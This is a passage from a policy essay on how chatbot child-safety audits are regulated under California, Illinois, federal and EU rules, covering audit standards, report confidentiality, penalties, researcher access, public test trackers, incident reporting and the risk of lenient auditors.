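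SB 1119 gives auditors somewhat more guidance, because it lists behaviours to prevent, such as excessive flattery. But operators need only take "reasonable measures" against them, and the auditor reports on whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. An operator could follow a sensible policy against excessive flattery and still have a chatbot that flatters users too much.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations, according to CIO Dive. But nobody has agreed on one. The software industry group BSA warned that SB 813 could prematurely favour particular methods and benchmarks. That concern is fair for emotional dependence, because if the state chose a poor measure, companies would spend years improving their scores on it.

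The objection is much weaker for suicide and self-harm, where clinicians broadly agree that a chatbot shouldn't supply methods and should point people towards help. A regulator could already set a pass mark there, such as no more than one failure in 1,000 crisis conversations, and keep part of the test secret so that companies can't train their models on it. For dependence, it could require companies to publish the same few figures every year, without a pass mark, until researchers know which ones predict harm. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on standards, made up of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies among others, and these groups could work on both measures.

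### Who reads the report

The operator, not the auditor, reports a child safety audit's findings to the state. It must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days, and one of its officers must confirm that the summary is accurate, though expressly not under penalty of perjury. It must also post a "high-level summary" for the public within 90 days.

The operator's summary for the Attorney General must describe any material breaches of the law. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list matters the auditor didn't assess and any serious gaps in access. These limitations are equally important, but the operator's summary doesn't have to include them. An auditor could report that the company had refused to provide its test results, and the Attorney General might never see this.

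The Attorney General can ask for the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. In practice, the Attorney General needs grounds for suspicion before seeing the report, which is the document most likely to provide them.

The legislature says it keeps the reports confidential to protect proprietary information. Confidentiality may also encourage staff to speak frankly to auditors. Both reasons support withholding the full report from the public, but not from the Attorney General. Curtis and Schiff would send every report to the FTC in confidence and have the agency publish yearly findings on common failures across the industry. Illinois goes further and makes companies publish the report with redactions.

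### What should follow a bad audit

SB 1119 doesn't require an operator to respond to its auditor's findings, whereas the DSA makes a company answer its auditor's recommendations. Before a riskier modification, the operator must ensure that an auditor performs an audit, but SB 1119's audit section doesn't require a good result for release. A bad audit can still help prosecutors prove a violation of the law's other duties.

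The Illinois law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher figure is no more than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The SAFE KIDS bill sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation per user for a missing safeguard, which would come to $100 million for 100,000 children.

Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to hire verifiers voluntarily, but a lenient verifier may help a company in court as much as a strict one. Compliance with Curtis and Schiff's bill, by contrast, would be no defence.

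If failing an audit could take a chatbot off the market, the company would have far more reason to find a lenient auditor, and an auditor's mistake could deprive millions of people of a useful product. A sensible process would give the company a short deadline to fix the problem, require someone the company did not choose to repeat the failed test, and suspend only the affected feature if it failed again.

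### Checks that don't need the company's consent

Besides auditors, independent researchers can examine a chatbot. Article 40 of the DSA lets them request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU and whether the companies' countermeasures work. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and their plans for protecting the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to do so.

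ChatGPT's designation brings it under these rules. Researchers could ask, for instance, how under-18s' late-night use changed after OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI might reply that ordinary conversation is not part of the designated search service. Article 40 does not cover small companion apps at all.

The SAFE KIDS bill offers researchers much less. The FTC could let them study combined, anonymous audit data on condition that they don't identify any provider. If they found that a fifth of chatbots handled suicidal children badly, they couldn't tell parents which ones.

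For public test trackers, such as the one from the security startup Gray Swan, outsiders run the same tests on several companies' models and publish the results by product name. This format would suit tests of how products handle crisis conversations. Testers can assess a new model within days of its release, and anyone can compare companies. The tests would have the limits of any test on a public product, and companies could train their models on scenarios they had seen. A company might also block the testers' accounts, so legislators would do well to protect good-faith testing.

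Incident reports can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack effective incident reporting, but it reports that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots within a year. Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many others went unreported or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

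Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its law is about catastrophes. SB 1119 requires no incident reports to the state. The SAFE KIDS bill would have the FTC define a reportable incident and accept reports from parents, teachers and researchers. If 30 parents described the same failure after the same update, an auditor would know what to test first.

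| Check | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher access under the DSA | Real usage data | Slow, and limited to the largest services |
| Public trackers | Fast comparisons between named products | No view of real users or of long personal histories |
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody expected | No reliable rate |

### The cost, and the danger of a captive audit industry

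California's Government Operations Agency expected its auditor scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier draft, and the final law lets the agency recover its costs from auditors, who will presumably pass them on to the companies they audit. Those companies will also pay for the audits and the staff time spent on them.

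Auditors' dependence on a handful of clients may be a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose ten operators are large enough to need a child safety audit, and a specialist firm audits three of them. If it gives one a bad report and that operator drops it, the firm loses a third of its chatbot work. A large accounting firm could survive that more easily, but it may hope to sell the same client tax advice or consulting.

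Some auditors share this concern. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that firms which do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest here, since rules that exclude cheap competitors would help established firms, but the Gujarat auditors behaved much as both writers fear.

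MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813, AB 1405 and the Illinois law. They may sincerely want outside checks, and OpenAI says it would prefer a single federal standard. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than new rivals can, and may expect to influence how auditors work. Their support is therefore poor evidence of whether the audits will be strict or lenient.

AB 1405's main protection is its register of auditors. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but it didn't stop the false reports. A parent in California who reads a high-level summary can't tell whether the auditor skipped half the tests, so someone has to repeat some of the tests.

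Auditing ten operators every two years would mean about five audits a year, so the state could afford to pay a university or another laboratory to repeat part of each one, using accounts that neither the operator nor its auditor knows about. Whoever repeats the tests would have to finish before the operator replaces the model.
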